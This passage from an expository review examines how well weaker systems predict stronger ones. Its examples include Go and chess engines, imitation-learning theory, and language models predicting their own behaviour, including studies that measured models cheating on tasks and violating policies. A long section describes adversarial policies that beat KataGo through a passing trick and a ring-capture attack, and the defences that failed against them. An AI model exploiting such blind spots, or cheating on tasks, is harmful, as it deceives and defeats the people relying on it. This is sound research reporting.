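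The same study shows that a network can be accurate on selected positions and still play poorly. As a comparison for their main method, the researchers trained the newer Leela network for 2,000 steps on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on the 100,000 puzzles, none of which were in its training set, and from 60% to 68% on a harder set. But its rating without search fell by 258 Elo, and it scored only 22% in 1,000 games against the original network. Another version, trained with a strong incentive to spread its probability over all legal moves, still solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles but lost 933 of 1,000 games.

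*Beyond Search-Imitation* attributes the 258-point loss to training on a fixed set of outside positions instead of positions from the network's own games. Most positions in a game are not puzzles, and a player that gets better at finding winning tactics can get worse at choosing moves when there are none. In Hex, the later batches did come from the network's own games, and its strength rose. But the network also had four times as many labels by then, so the gain can't be attributed to the source of the positions alone. The puzzle result concerns known solutions, not a search's choices, but it shows that better prediction in decisive positions does not guarantee stronger play, because choices elsewhere can get worse.

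In ordinary training, too, a network can get stronger without becoming more accurate. In an earlier run of the program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, the network kept getting stronger after its accuracy on a fixed set of positions had largely levelled off. Silver and colleagues found that using one network instead of separate ones for moves and values slightly reduced accuracy at predicting human professionals' moves, but made the program about 600 Elo stronger. They attribute the gain partly to faster computation, but mainly to the two tasks pushing the network towards features useful for both.

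### Prediction at greater search depths

Egri-Nagy and Törmänen also varied the depth of the search while keeping the network fixed. They searched the position in which AlphaGo played its famous move 37 against Lee Sedol, repeating the search seven times at each number of visits. Except in the smallest searches, which had not yet settled, the divergence between the network and the search grew as the number of visits increased.

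This partly fits Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that a predictor's surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. A deeper search plays better, and here it was also further from the network's prediction. But one position cannot establish that the growth is proportional, and some of the growth may come from the measure. A longer search tends to concentrate its visits on its most-visited move, which can increase the divergence even if that move stays the same, as in the three-move example of the previous section. Changes in the most-visited move are better evidence, and the disagreement between the 600-visit and 10,000-visit chess searches shows that these are common too.

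KataGo's network guides the search it predicts, but it still misses that search's first choice about two times in five. This favourable case therefore supports the claim that a weaker player can predict a stronger one only approximately, and only for a search of a given depth.

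## Predicting a strong player that was not built from the predictor

AlphaGo Zero's network predicts the moves chosen by a search that uses the same network at every step. To test how much this matters, researchers can train a new network to predict the choices of a strong player that was built independently of it. The new network has the same other advantages, since the strong player can still label as many positions as training needs and the rules are still known. Several groups have run versions of this test with chess engines, human players and language models.

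### Learning from Stockfish

The first large test used Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, as the teacher. Stockfish searches differently from AlphaGo Zero and evaluates positions with its own small network. Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's evaluations. Their largest transformer had 270 million parameters, and Stockfish did not use it in its search.

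The researchers started with 10 million human games from Lichess, which contain about 530 million different positions. Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. This produced 15.3 billion values, which would take one copy of Stockfish about 24 years of continuous work. The transformer learned to predict these values. To play, it predicts the value of every legal move and chooses the move with the highest one, without search.

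The transformer reached a tournament rating of 2,299, while its teacher, Stockfish, reached 2,711. By the Elo formula, the transformer would score about 9% against Stockfish at that setting. It solved 95.4% of the 10,000 test puzzles, and Stockfish solved 99.8%. Memorisation cannot explain the transformer's puzzle score, because only about 1% of the puzzle positions were in the training data. Chess masters who studied its games found that when it lost to other programs, it was usually because of a single tactical mistake.

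A 9-million-parameter version had a rating of 2,025, and a 136-million-parameter version had a rating of 2,259. A final doubling in size added only 40 points. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a perfect copy of Stockfish is still out of reach, and they do not know whether larger networks would close the gap.

In the same tournament, the gap between network and search was no smaller for programs that search with their own network. Leela's and AlphaZero's networks, playing like the transformer by evaluating the position after each legal move, fell 440 and 478 points short of the full programs, while the transformer fell 412 points short of Stockfish. The comparison is rough because each gap depends on how long the program searches, and because Leela's and AlphaZero's networks had learned to predict game results instead of a search's evaluations. But these results give no sign that a network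 needs to be part of its teacher to approach the teacher's strength.

### What the teacher reveals

Ruoss and colleagues also tested which kind of label works best, using 9-million-parameter networks and 1 million games. One network learned to predict Stockfish's value for every legal move, another its value for the position as a whole, and a third only its best move. The Elo columns give each network's lead over the one that learned only best moves.

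| Label | Matched Stockfish's move | Puzzles solved | Elo lead, same games | Elo lead, same number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | 63.0% | 83.3% | 492 | 252 |
| Value of the position | 58.5% | 77.5% | 257 | 264 |
| Best move only | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0 | 0 |

Move values do better in the first three columns of figures partly because there are more of them. A million games provide about 1.6 billion move values, but only about 55 million position values or best moves. When each network trained on 40 million labels, move values and position values worked about equally well, while best moves remained about 250 points behind.

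The researchers' main explanation is that a best-move label leaves out how good the other moves were. They suspect that labels with a probability for every move, like AlphaGo Zero's search targets, would remove most of the disadvantage. An external opponent usually reveals only the moves it plays, so its predictor would have the least informative of these labels. But the loss is much larger in playing strength than in move-match accuracy. Learning from best moves instead of position values lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points.

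A further experiment varied the teacher's thinking time from 0.05 to 0.5 seconds per move. The researchers trained a separate network on each version of Stockfish and tested it against that same version. Accuracy was 62.2% for the fastest version and 63.0% for the slowest. Similar set-ups elsewhere in the paper varied by about as much, so this difference is too small to be meaningful, but a teacher with ten times as long to think was no harder to predict.

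This seems to conflict with the evidence from KataGo and chess that deeper searches move further from the network's prediction. But those measurements kept the network fixed while the search grew deeper, whereas here each network was trained on the labels of the teacher it had to predict. A deeper search may therefore differ more from an existing network's predictions without being harder for a network to learn.

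### Learning from another network's search

Stockfish differs from its student in so many ways that the experiment cannot isolate the effect of any one difference. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) made a narrower comparison in *Chessformer*, using Leela Chess Zero. Chessformer is a transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a separate input. In early experiments, the researchers trained some Chessformer networks on self-play games by convolutional networks, an older design, and others on self-play games by Chessformer networks. The two groups were virtually equal in strength.

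Monroe and colleagues infer that the teacher's strength matters far more than which network its search uses, but they give no figures for this comparison. The two kinds of teacher also probably used the same search method, so the result applies only to a small departure from self-play.

Their main experiments used a fixed set of games from a 2024 Leela run, in which a 100-million-parameter transformer searched 600 positions per move. They kept only games played after the program's strength had levelled off. The new networks learned to predict the results of this search but never guided it, so there was no training loop like AlphaGo Zero's. The largest, with 191 million parameters, still became stronger than the network that had generated its games.

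Four much smaller networks, with 2.5 to 4 million parameters, matched the Leela search's choice in 56.6% to 58.5% of 1.4 million test positions. Monroe and colleagues note that even a perfect predictor would score well below 100%, because Leela's self-play involves chance and some positions have several good moves. KataGo's far larger network matched its own search about 61% of the time, though in a different game and with a much deeper search. This suggests that the four small networks were not at a great disadvantage, even though Leela's search was not built from them.

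The most accurate of the four shared a design feature with Leela's network, a method of representing how squares on the board relate to each other. A network of similar size without it was 1.9 percentage points less accurate. The feature probably helps because it is a better way to represent chess, rather than because it makes the predictor resemble its teacher. It also improved the prediction of human moves by 0.7 points, and people do not share the network's design.

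### Predicting human players

Human players resemble the network even less than Stockfish does, and they can't label billions of positions. But Go and chess servers have recorded enormous numbers of human moves.

Silver and colleagues compared AlphaGo Zero with a network trained on amateurs' games. The human-trained network matched 54.3% of the moves in professional games. AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player, but its network matched 49.0%, and a larger version trained for 40 days matched 51.3%. So playing strength does not make up for having no examples of the player to be predicted, or at least of similar players.

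The difference is notably small. AlphaGo Zero's network predicted about 90% as many professional moves as the network trained on human games. Much of a professional's predictability must come from the game itself, because any strong player will find many of the same moves.

However, AlphaGo Zero's network was better at forecasting who would win the professional games. Its mean squared error was 0.177, compared with 0.207 for the human-trained network and 0.25 for always forecasting even chances. The paper's main text states that the human-trained network forecast outcomes better, but the reported errors show the opposite.

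Maia-3, a Chessformer network with 79 million parameters, is the best current predictor of human chess moves. Monroe and colleagues trained it on Lichess blitz games by players of all levels. It receives the current position, the seven before it and both players' ratings. On 884,049 test positions, it predicted 57.1% of the moves people played. The previous best program predicted 55.9%, using search and more than four times as many parameters.

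Enlarging the network improved predictions several times more for strong players than for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the player that no predictor can remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's limitations and which a better predictor can reduce. Weak players make simple but inconsistent choices. A small network can already learn whatever is predictable about them, and accuracy levels off at around 50%. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons are more sophisticated, so a larger network can learn more about them than a small one.

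If this is right, a much smarter player might be highly predictable in principle and still hard for a weaker predictor to forecast. Maia-3's accuracy drops for games rated above about 2600. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether players at that level are really less predictable or whether the network is too weak to predict them.

*Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) provides evidence that the network is too weak. Carlson's program takes the 16 most likely moves according to a smaller version of Maia-3, evaluates them with Stockfish, and adjusts their probabilities with a small additional network. On blitz moves by players rated above 3000, this raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% and cut the log loss by 18.5%.

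To check that the improvement came from Stockfish, Carlson trained two versions on the same data, with and without the engine's evaluations. The evaluations reduced log loss by 2.3% for players rated 2800 to 2900, by 5.1% for those rated 2900 to 3000, and by 9.6% above 3000. The version without them barely improved on Maia-3. Replacing Stockfish with Leela gave similar results up to 3000 and a smaller gain above that. The benefit was greatest where the move Maia-3 predicted had a tactical flaw and the human avoided it.

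Most of the raw data above a 3000 rating came from bots and accounts that Lichess had flagged for violating its rules, and Carlson removed these. Some of the 105 players left in that group may still have secretly used an engine, and Stockfish would predict their moves too well. Go provides a check, because strong Go engines were not yet available in 2014 and 2015. Adding a search improved predictions for Go professionals but not for amateurs, and the gain was about as large for professional games from those years as for games from 2025.

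A predictor can therefore improve by doing some of the strong player's calculation itself, using a search unrelated to how that player thinks. But Stockfish is much stronger than any human player, so Maia-3 with its help is no longer a weaker agent predicting a stronger one. No such aid would exist for predicting an agent smarter than every available tool.

### Whether a wide skill gap hurts

A weak learner might fail to learn from a teacher that is too far ahead. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (Zhang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this with a small language model, Qwen2-7B, in six games that included Connect Four, tic-tac-toe and a simple form of poker. The teachers were tree searches that ran between 5 and 1,000 simulations per move. Before training, the model's win rate was about 35% against the weakest search and about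 5% against the strongest.

Zhang and colleagues let two equally strong searches play each other, kept the moves that usually led to a win, and trained the model to imitate those moves. This improved its results against a set of test opponents. As the searches grew stronger, the benefit rose and then fell, with the best results coming from a search with only five simulations. They suggest that a large skill gap and very different strategies hinder learning.

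The way they chose moves may also explain this result. Two strong players always draw at tic-tac-toe, so a method that keeps only winning moves would discard most of their moves. The strongest teachers may therefore have supplied fewer useful examples, or examples from fewer kinds of position. The study also measured how well the model played after training, so it does not show directly that the stronger teachers were harder to predict.

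The chess results are hard to reconcile with a general rule that wide gaps prevent learning. The networks that learned from Stockfish began with random weights, so the gap was very wide at first. But they had billions of labels, whereas each experiment with the language model used only about a thousand games per opponent, so a wide gap may matter mainly when examples are scarce.

### Whether language models predict themselves best

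Language models allow a more direct test of whether a system has an advantage in predicting itself. Researchers can have a model predict its own behaviour and then have a different model predict the same behaviour from the same examples.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict simple properties of short answers, such as the second character of a model's answer to a given prompt. They trained Meta's Llama 70B on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour, and OpenAI's more capable GPT-4o on the same number about Llama's. Neither model could reason in writing before it answered. The table gives each model's accuracy on kinds of prompt that were not in the training data.

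| Predictor | Predicting Llama 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so general ability cannot explain the difference. More examples did not remove the difference either, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about its new behaviour. Where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time. They suggest that the model simulates itself by internally working out what it would answer and then identifying the property it was asked about. This would resemble the self-model in AlphaGo Zero,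 which uses its own network to represent the other player.

The advantage disappeared in other tasks. Models were no better at predicting properties of long outputs, such as the main character's name in a story they would write, than guessing the most common answer. This fits the explanation, because a model can't simulate a whole story in one step. A model also had no advantage in predicting whether it would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%.

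Later work has questioned what the original result means. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the objection that models are better at predicting any model similar to themselves, and predict themselves best only because no other model is more similar. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed and cites a 2025 test by Song and colleagues, in which models' judgements about matters such as grammar tracked their own probabilities no better than they tracked other models' probabilities.

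Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that Binder and colleagues' models have information that outsiders lack, but they object that a model can simulate itself without representing or monitoring its own internal states. This objection matters for claims about introspection but much less for prediction, since a system that predicts itself by running itself still has an advantage over outsiders.

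A larger test, reported in *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), found almost no such advantage in realistic behaviour. It used nine evaluations of behaviour such as giving in to pressure, cheating on tasks and violating policies. Blandfort and Pawar asked models, including recent ones from leading laboratories, how often they would behave in a given way in different situations, and compared the answers with what the models did. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relationship.

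| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only the type of situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts itself from its record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model predicts it from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model predicts itself from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model predicts AI agents in general from the exact test questions | 0.28 |
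| Average behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The best predictor relied on measurements of the other models and used no input from the model being predicted. This worked better than asking the model because much of the behaviour was common to all the models. All of these methods did poorly on the evaluations of policy violations, where most of the variation was specific to each model.

The two studies differ in their methods as well as their results. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict themselves and tested them on answers about a word long. Blandfort and Pawar mostly used models without such training, and many of their situations involved long interactions. When they did train models on the models' own records, some predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour being predicted. So far, being the same system has helped mainly when the behaviour is brief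 enough to simulate in one step and the model has been trained to do so.

### A source of labels or a condition for learning

AlphaGo Zero began with random play and had no stronger player to copy, so it had to create one through self-play. Ruoss and colleagues' method needs a strong teacher from the start, and they consider it unlikely to surpass that teacher by much. But once a strong teacher and its labels exist, the chess results suggest that a separately built network can learn from them about as well as one trained in the self-play loop. If so, the loop's main contribution is the teacher it creates, and the resemblance between teacher and student may be a by-product.

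This conclusion rests on indirect comparisons. None of these studies took two identical networks, trained one on its own search and the other on an unrelated search of equal strength with the same number of labels, and then compared their accuracy. Monroe and colleagues' early experiments come closest, but they compared playing strength instead of accuracy.

Binder and colleagues' result seems to suggest the opposite, since GPT-4o never predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, however many examples it was given. A likely reason for the difference is that Stockfish and its student both look for good moves, whereas nothing outside Llama determines which word it will use to continue a sentence. A student that learns to recognise good moves will therefore predict many of Stockfish's choices without resembling it. Llama can predict its own output by running itself, but another model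 has to learn Llama's habits one by one.

By this reasoning, an external opponent would be most predictable when it has few good ways to reach its goal, and least predictable when it has many equally good ones. Failing to predict which of several equally good moves it will pick does the predictor little harm. But the predictor still has to know which moves are good, and the transformer that learned this from Stockfish needed billions of evaluations, which Stockfish could provide for any position.

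## What unlimited labelled positions supply

A teacher that can label any position on demand, such as Stockfish or AlphaGo Zero's search, supplies four things. A record of an external opponent's past moves lacks most of them.

| What the learner needs | Teacher on demand | Record of an external opponent's moves |
|---|---|---|
| Many labels | As many as the computing budget allows | As many as the opponent happens to have revealed |
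| Labels in positions the learner itself reaches | Yes | Only the opponent's replies in past games against the learner |
| A weight for every legal move | Yes | No, only the move played |
| Answers about positions that never arose | Yes | No |

An opponent that plays in public every day may leave a long record. A model that predicts this opponent could then have plenty of labels but none in the positions where they would help most.

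### The number of labels

Learners need many labels because positions in complex games rarely recur. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) used 400-visit KataGo searches to label positions from the middle of games between strong amateurs, with training sets of 100,000 and 1 million positions. Copying the label of the most similar training position matched KataGo's move 1.7% of the time, compared with 0.35% for a random legal move. A predictor therefore has to learn general patterns from its labels rather than look up the answer. KataGo's own network, without search, matched the move 74.0% of the time. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen measured 61%, but their searches were 250 times as long and their network was older.

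Records of other players' games are a poor substitute for KataGo's. The strong amateurs' moves matched KataGo's choice in only 39.5% of these positions, so labels taken from their games would be wrong about six times in ten.

Even a teacher that labels positions on demand takes computing power. Anthony and colleagues could use search to label hundreds of thousands of Hex positions. But to train a network to estimate who was winning, they needed results from more than 100,000 separate games. Playing that many games with the search would have taken far more computing power than they had, so they used games that the network played on its own.

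### Labels in the learner's own positions

A network trained only on an expert's games learns only from the positions that the expert reaches. When the network then plays its own games, this can lead to compounding error, in which one mistake takes the network into a position unlike any in its training data, where it is more likely to make another.

Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell showed in 2010 that if a learner chooses differently from the expert in a fraction ε of the positions in the expert's own games, its total penalty is at most εT² higher than the expert's.

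*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) compares this with a learner whose error rate is ε in the positions it reaches itself. That learner's extra cost is at most uεT, where u is the most one wrong choice can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the first limit is 0.01 × 100² = 100. That is the highest cost the task allows, so the limit guarantees nothing. The second limit, with u = 1, is 0.01 × 100 = 1.

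A 1% error rate can do far more damage when one mistake leads to others. Suppose a learner has a 1% chance of erring at each step until its first mistake, then gets every remaining step wrong. It will make a mistake in about 63% of its 100-step runs and average about 37 wrong steps per run. A learner that errs 1% of the time regardless of its earlier mistakes will average one wrong step per run.

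The limit is smaller only if mistakes can be repaired. The value of u is small when an expert could get back on course within a few steps, but it can be as large as T when one wrong choice ruins everything that follows. In that case, labelling the learner's own positions does not improve the guarantee.

Ross and colleagues' method for getting such labels is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It has four steps.

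1. Train a network on the expert's games.
2. Let the network play, and record the positions it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those positions.
4. Add the answers to the existing labels, train a new network on all of them, and return to step 2.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game, on a track the kart could fall off. A human expert provided the steering. When the program trained only on the expert's own laps, more laps did not reduce falls. Those laps were much alike, and few contained a recovery from a mistake. DAgger used about 1,000 labelled images per round, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell.

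The same problem appeared in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance, so a program trained only on the expert's games often ended up pressed against an obstacle and had not learned how to get free. More expert games did not help, but labels collected while the program was stuck did.

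The benefit was smaller in a third test, reading handwritten words one letter at a time, where DAgger raised accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%. The program used its previous guess as a clue to the next letter, but it got most of its information from the image. Labels in the learner's own positions are therefore most useful when its earlier choices strongly affect what it faces next.

### When recorded games are enough

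Later work showed that learning from recorded games is less fragile than researchers had concluded from these limits. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners that receive an expert's recorded games and cannot ask the expert anything. They proved that if such a learner minimises log loss over n recorded games, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra cost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n.

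R is the highest total cost a game can have, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses between. For example, if there are a million candidate policies, δ is 5%, and only the final result counts (so R = 1), then with 10,000 recorded games the extra cost is at most about 0.014, however long each game is. Real neural networks can represent far more than a million policies, so they may need more games.

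If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T, and the number of games needed for a given extra cost grows in proportion to T, rather than T² as in the older analysis. Going from 10 steps to 100 would require ten times as many games instead of a hundred times.

The proof uses the fact that the learner and the expert reach the same positions until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in a game is therefore the same whichever of them is playing, so recorded expert games are enough to estimate it. Ross and Bagnell's limit still holds for a learner with a given ε, but a learner that minimises log loss can reach a much smaller ε from the same number of games than the older analysis assumed.

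Foster and colleagues also proved that, under the same general conditions, no method that queries the expert can do better for every set of candidate policies.

The conditions are that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, the learner uses one shared set of weights for all steps, and the learner can represent the expert's exact policy. A network much weaker than the player it predicts may well not meet the last condition, since even Ruoss and colleagues' largest transformer fell short of Stockfish.

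Foster and colleagues met the condition in their own experiments by giving each imitator the same network design as its expert. The imitator's shortfall did not increase with episode length in a walking task or an Atari game, but it did in a task that involved closing brackets in the right order. The researchers explain that longer sequences required a more complex network to represent the expert.

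If the best policy the learner can represent still differs from the expert's in 1% of positions, the old problem can return. For the simplest form of imitation, which counts mismatched moves, the limit over 100 steps is again at least 100, no matter how many games the learner has. Log loss avoids this if the mismatch is small under a stricter measure that compares whole games.

Experts that choose partly at random are also harder to learn from. The gap between the learner's performance and the expert's then generally shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of games, so halving it takes four times as many games instead of twice as many.

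### Forecasting several moves ahead

If a forecaster sees each of the opponent's moves before it predicts the next, a wrong prediction does not change the position it faces, as a wrong move would if it were playing in the opponent's place. Its errors therefore do not compound, and a forecaster with a 1% error rate on the opponent's games will be wrong about once in 100 moves.

Prediction errors compound when a forecaster predicts a whole sequence, because each prediction starts from a position that depends on the earlier predictions. At Maia-3's accuracy of about 57% per move, a ten-move forecast would be entirely right only about 0.4% of the time if errors were independent. A forecaster that plays half of those moves itself has to predict only five, and would get them all right about 6% of the time. Even KataGo's network, at 74% per move, would correctly predict ten of its search's choices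 in a row only about 5% of the time.

Errors are not really independent. A series of forced captures may be easy to predict from start to finish, while a quiet position may offer five reasonable moves at every turn. But a long forecast will usually get at least one move wrong unless accuracy per move is very high.

A forecaster that also plays against the opponent chooses moves partly by predicting the replies, so it will tend to favour moves to which it wrongly expects a weak reply. These choices can lead the game towards positions where its predictions are bad, and a record of the opponent's games against other players may contain few such positions.

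### Weights for every move and positions that never arose

The chess networks learned more from move values than from best moves, but Foster and colleagues show that in some tasks value labels help only a learner that can also visit positions reached through its own play.

In some specially constructed two-step tasks, the expert's behaviour is very complex but the value of each choice is simple. A learner that could act for itself and see the expert's value for every option matched the expert's results after a few attempts. A learner that had those values only for recorded games needed more games the more complex the expert's behaviour was, as did a learner that could act for itself but saw only the expert's choices. In such a task, adding move values to the record of an opponent's games would not make up for the positions missing from it.

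Another example shows the difference between positions a learner happens to reach and positions it deliberately asks about. There are two possible experts, and one special position would immediately reveal which one the learner faces. The expert never goes there, so the position doesn't appear in its recorded games. DAgger doesn't go there either, because it only follows its current policy, without exploring. A learner that deliberately visits the position identifies the expert after very few attempts.

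Foster and colleagues call these examples somewhat contrived, and the examples do not show how often real tasks have this structure. But an external opponent's record has a similar gap, since it contains nothing about situations the opponent avoids or has never faced.

### A weak Go program that beat KataGo

The clearest evidence that access to an opponent can matter more than playing strength comes from Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes programs, called adversaries, trained specifically to beat KataGo. The researchers could enter any position into KataGo's network and read its output, but they could not see the network's weights, and the adversaries had to win by making legal moves. Each version of KataGo they attacked was a fixed copy that did not learn from its losses.

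An adversary starts with random weights and trains much as AlphaGo Zero does, except that it plays against KataGo instead of itself and learns only from its own turns. Its opponent gets harder to beat over time, with later versions of KataGo and more search.

An ordinary search would use the adversary's own network to predict KataGo's replies. That network is the wrong model of KataGo, so the attack replaces it in two main ways. The sampling variant draws each reply from KataGo's policy network. This describes KataGo exactly when it plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it searches. The recursive variant runs KataGo's search at each of KataGo's turns. This is exact except for some randomness in the search, but it multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

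The adversary therefore had everything an on-demand teacher can supply. It could query KataGo as often as its computing budget allowed, both in positions it reached and in positions it only considered, and each query returned a probability for every move.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo's network playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. When the researchers prevented KataGo from passing while the result could still change, the adversary lost all 1,000 of its games.

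They then trained a second adversary against the patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning is often above 99% until just before the capture. The table gives the second adversary's results against unpatched KataGo. The adversary used the sampling variant with 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
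|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. But both adversaries lose to human amateurs, so they did not beat KataGo by being better at Go in general. Training the second adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The result does not seem limited to KataGo. The paper cites Timbers and colleagues, who used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero. They won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

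### Defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The existing adversary soon stopped working and won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used search. The researchers then trained the adversary further against updated versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits.

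In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) retested this defence and tried two others. One was a nine-round arms race in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. For each defended program, the table shows how adversaries trained against it performed. The 27% figure comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

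| Defended program | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All these adversaries used some version of the ring attack. People find the differences between the versions minor and can defend against each about equally well, but KataGo's defences against one version did not work against the next.

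A separate adversary beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits with a different trick. KataGo gives away two stones and then can't recapture because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. A commenter under *Beyond the Board*, a LessWrong post about the research, notes that this blind spot is only two or three moves deep.

The defences did make attacks harder. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the program from the nine-round arms race, using less than 5% of the computation used to train that program. The adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

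*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combines convolutional and transformer layers in one network. In tests based on 24 recorded games, this lowered the original adversary's success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. But resisting an old adversary is weak evidence that a network can resist a new one. The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' vision transformer at 512 visits. After further training against that program, the adversary won 78%, even when the program searched 128 times as many positions.

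KataGo was still being trained to correct particular blind spots in April 2025, according to its *Extra Networks*, a list of alternative versions of the program. In 2026 it adopted a new transformer-based design. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that the new design misreads complicated fights less often. That improvement is in ordinary analysis. The earlier defences suggest that finding out whether the ring attack still works would require an adversary trained against the new design.

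### Whether unlimited queries explain the wins

The evidence indicates that the weaker program won largely because it could query a fixed opponent without limit, but this access was not the only cause.

The adversary got the replies in its lookahead by running KataGo's own network, rather than by learning to predict KataGo the way AlphaGo Zero's network learns to predict its search. This resembles working out Deep Blue's moves by following its program, which Vinge's principle allows. The researchers considered training a separate network to imitate KataGo, but expected it to need very many examples if it started from random weights. Earlier attackers had used tens of millions of time steps to imitate opponents in simpler control tasks.

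Accurate answers can affect how often an adversary wins. Against KataGo with eight visits, the first adversary won 88% of games with the recursive variant and only 15% with the sampling variant. Both variants used the same adversary network, so the difference came from simulating KataGo more accurately, which took more computation.

The second adversary did not need such accuracy, because the weakness it exploited was severe and KataGo's search usually failed to correct it. It used the sampling variant, which predicts KataGo's moves as if KataGo did not search, and still won most of its games at 10 million visits. In tests up to 128 visits, the recursive variant gave it no further advantage.

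Without further training, the second adversary won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. People have beaten both programs with the ring attack, so a lack of weaknesses cannot explain the low win rates. The adversary was using KataGo's network to predict these other programs, and it had never trained against them. Both factors probably hurt it, but the test can't separate their effects.

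One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the ring attack by studying the adversary's games. Playing without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He even won after giving it a nine-stone handicap, normally an overwhelming advantage. So a person could exploit the weakness without making any queries, although the adversary had needed a huge number to discover it.

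Finding the weaknesses was the hard part. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and the researchers knew of no one who had exploited these weaknesses before. The same commenter under *Beyond the Board* explains that rings of stones are rare in self-play, so KataGo had too few examples to learn how to handle them. Tseng and colleagues also suspect self-play, since an opponent that chooses moves the same way may never expose a shared mistake. Unlimited queries would have been much less useful against an opponent without such a weakness.

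None of these experiments limited an attacker to a record of KataGo's past games, so they cannot show how much of the win rate depended on querying KataGo. They give better evidence that the opponent had to stay fixed. An adversary that had won 97% of its games won none against a later network, and needed about 50% more training to recover part of its success.

Defending against a known attack also takes less computation than finding a new one. In the nine-round arms race, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating the defended program while an adversary is still learning to beat it, so that the adversary has no fixed opponent to query.

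## What a shared model of the game supplies

AlphaGo Zero's network doesn't have to learn which moves are legal, what they do or what counts as winning, because it and the search it predicts share an exact model of the game. An external opponent may have a better model of the game than its predictor, or may be playing a different game.

### Where the shared model enters the search

The network and the search have five things in common, and each enters the search tree at a particular place.

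| What they share | Where it enters the search tree | How an external opponent may differ |
|---|---|---|
| The current position | The starting point of every simulation | It may see things the predictor cannot |
| The legal moves | The branches at each position | It may have options the predictor doesn't know about |
| The effects of each move | The position at the end of each branch | It may know of effects the predictor has missed |
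| The goal | The score where a game ends, and the value estimates before that | It may want something else |
| A self-model | The probabilities for the other side's replies | It may choose differently |

The first four come from the rules. The AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), lists what the programmers built in. The search uses the rules to work out the position after each sequence of moves, recognise the end of a game and score it. The rules also fix the form of the network's output, which has a place for each way a piece can move, so the network cannot predict a kind of move that its designers left out.

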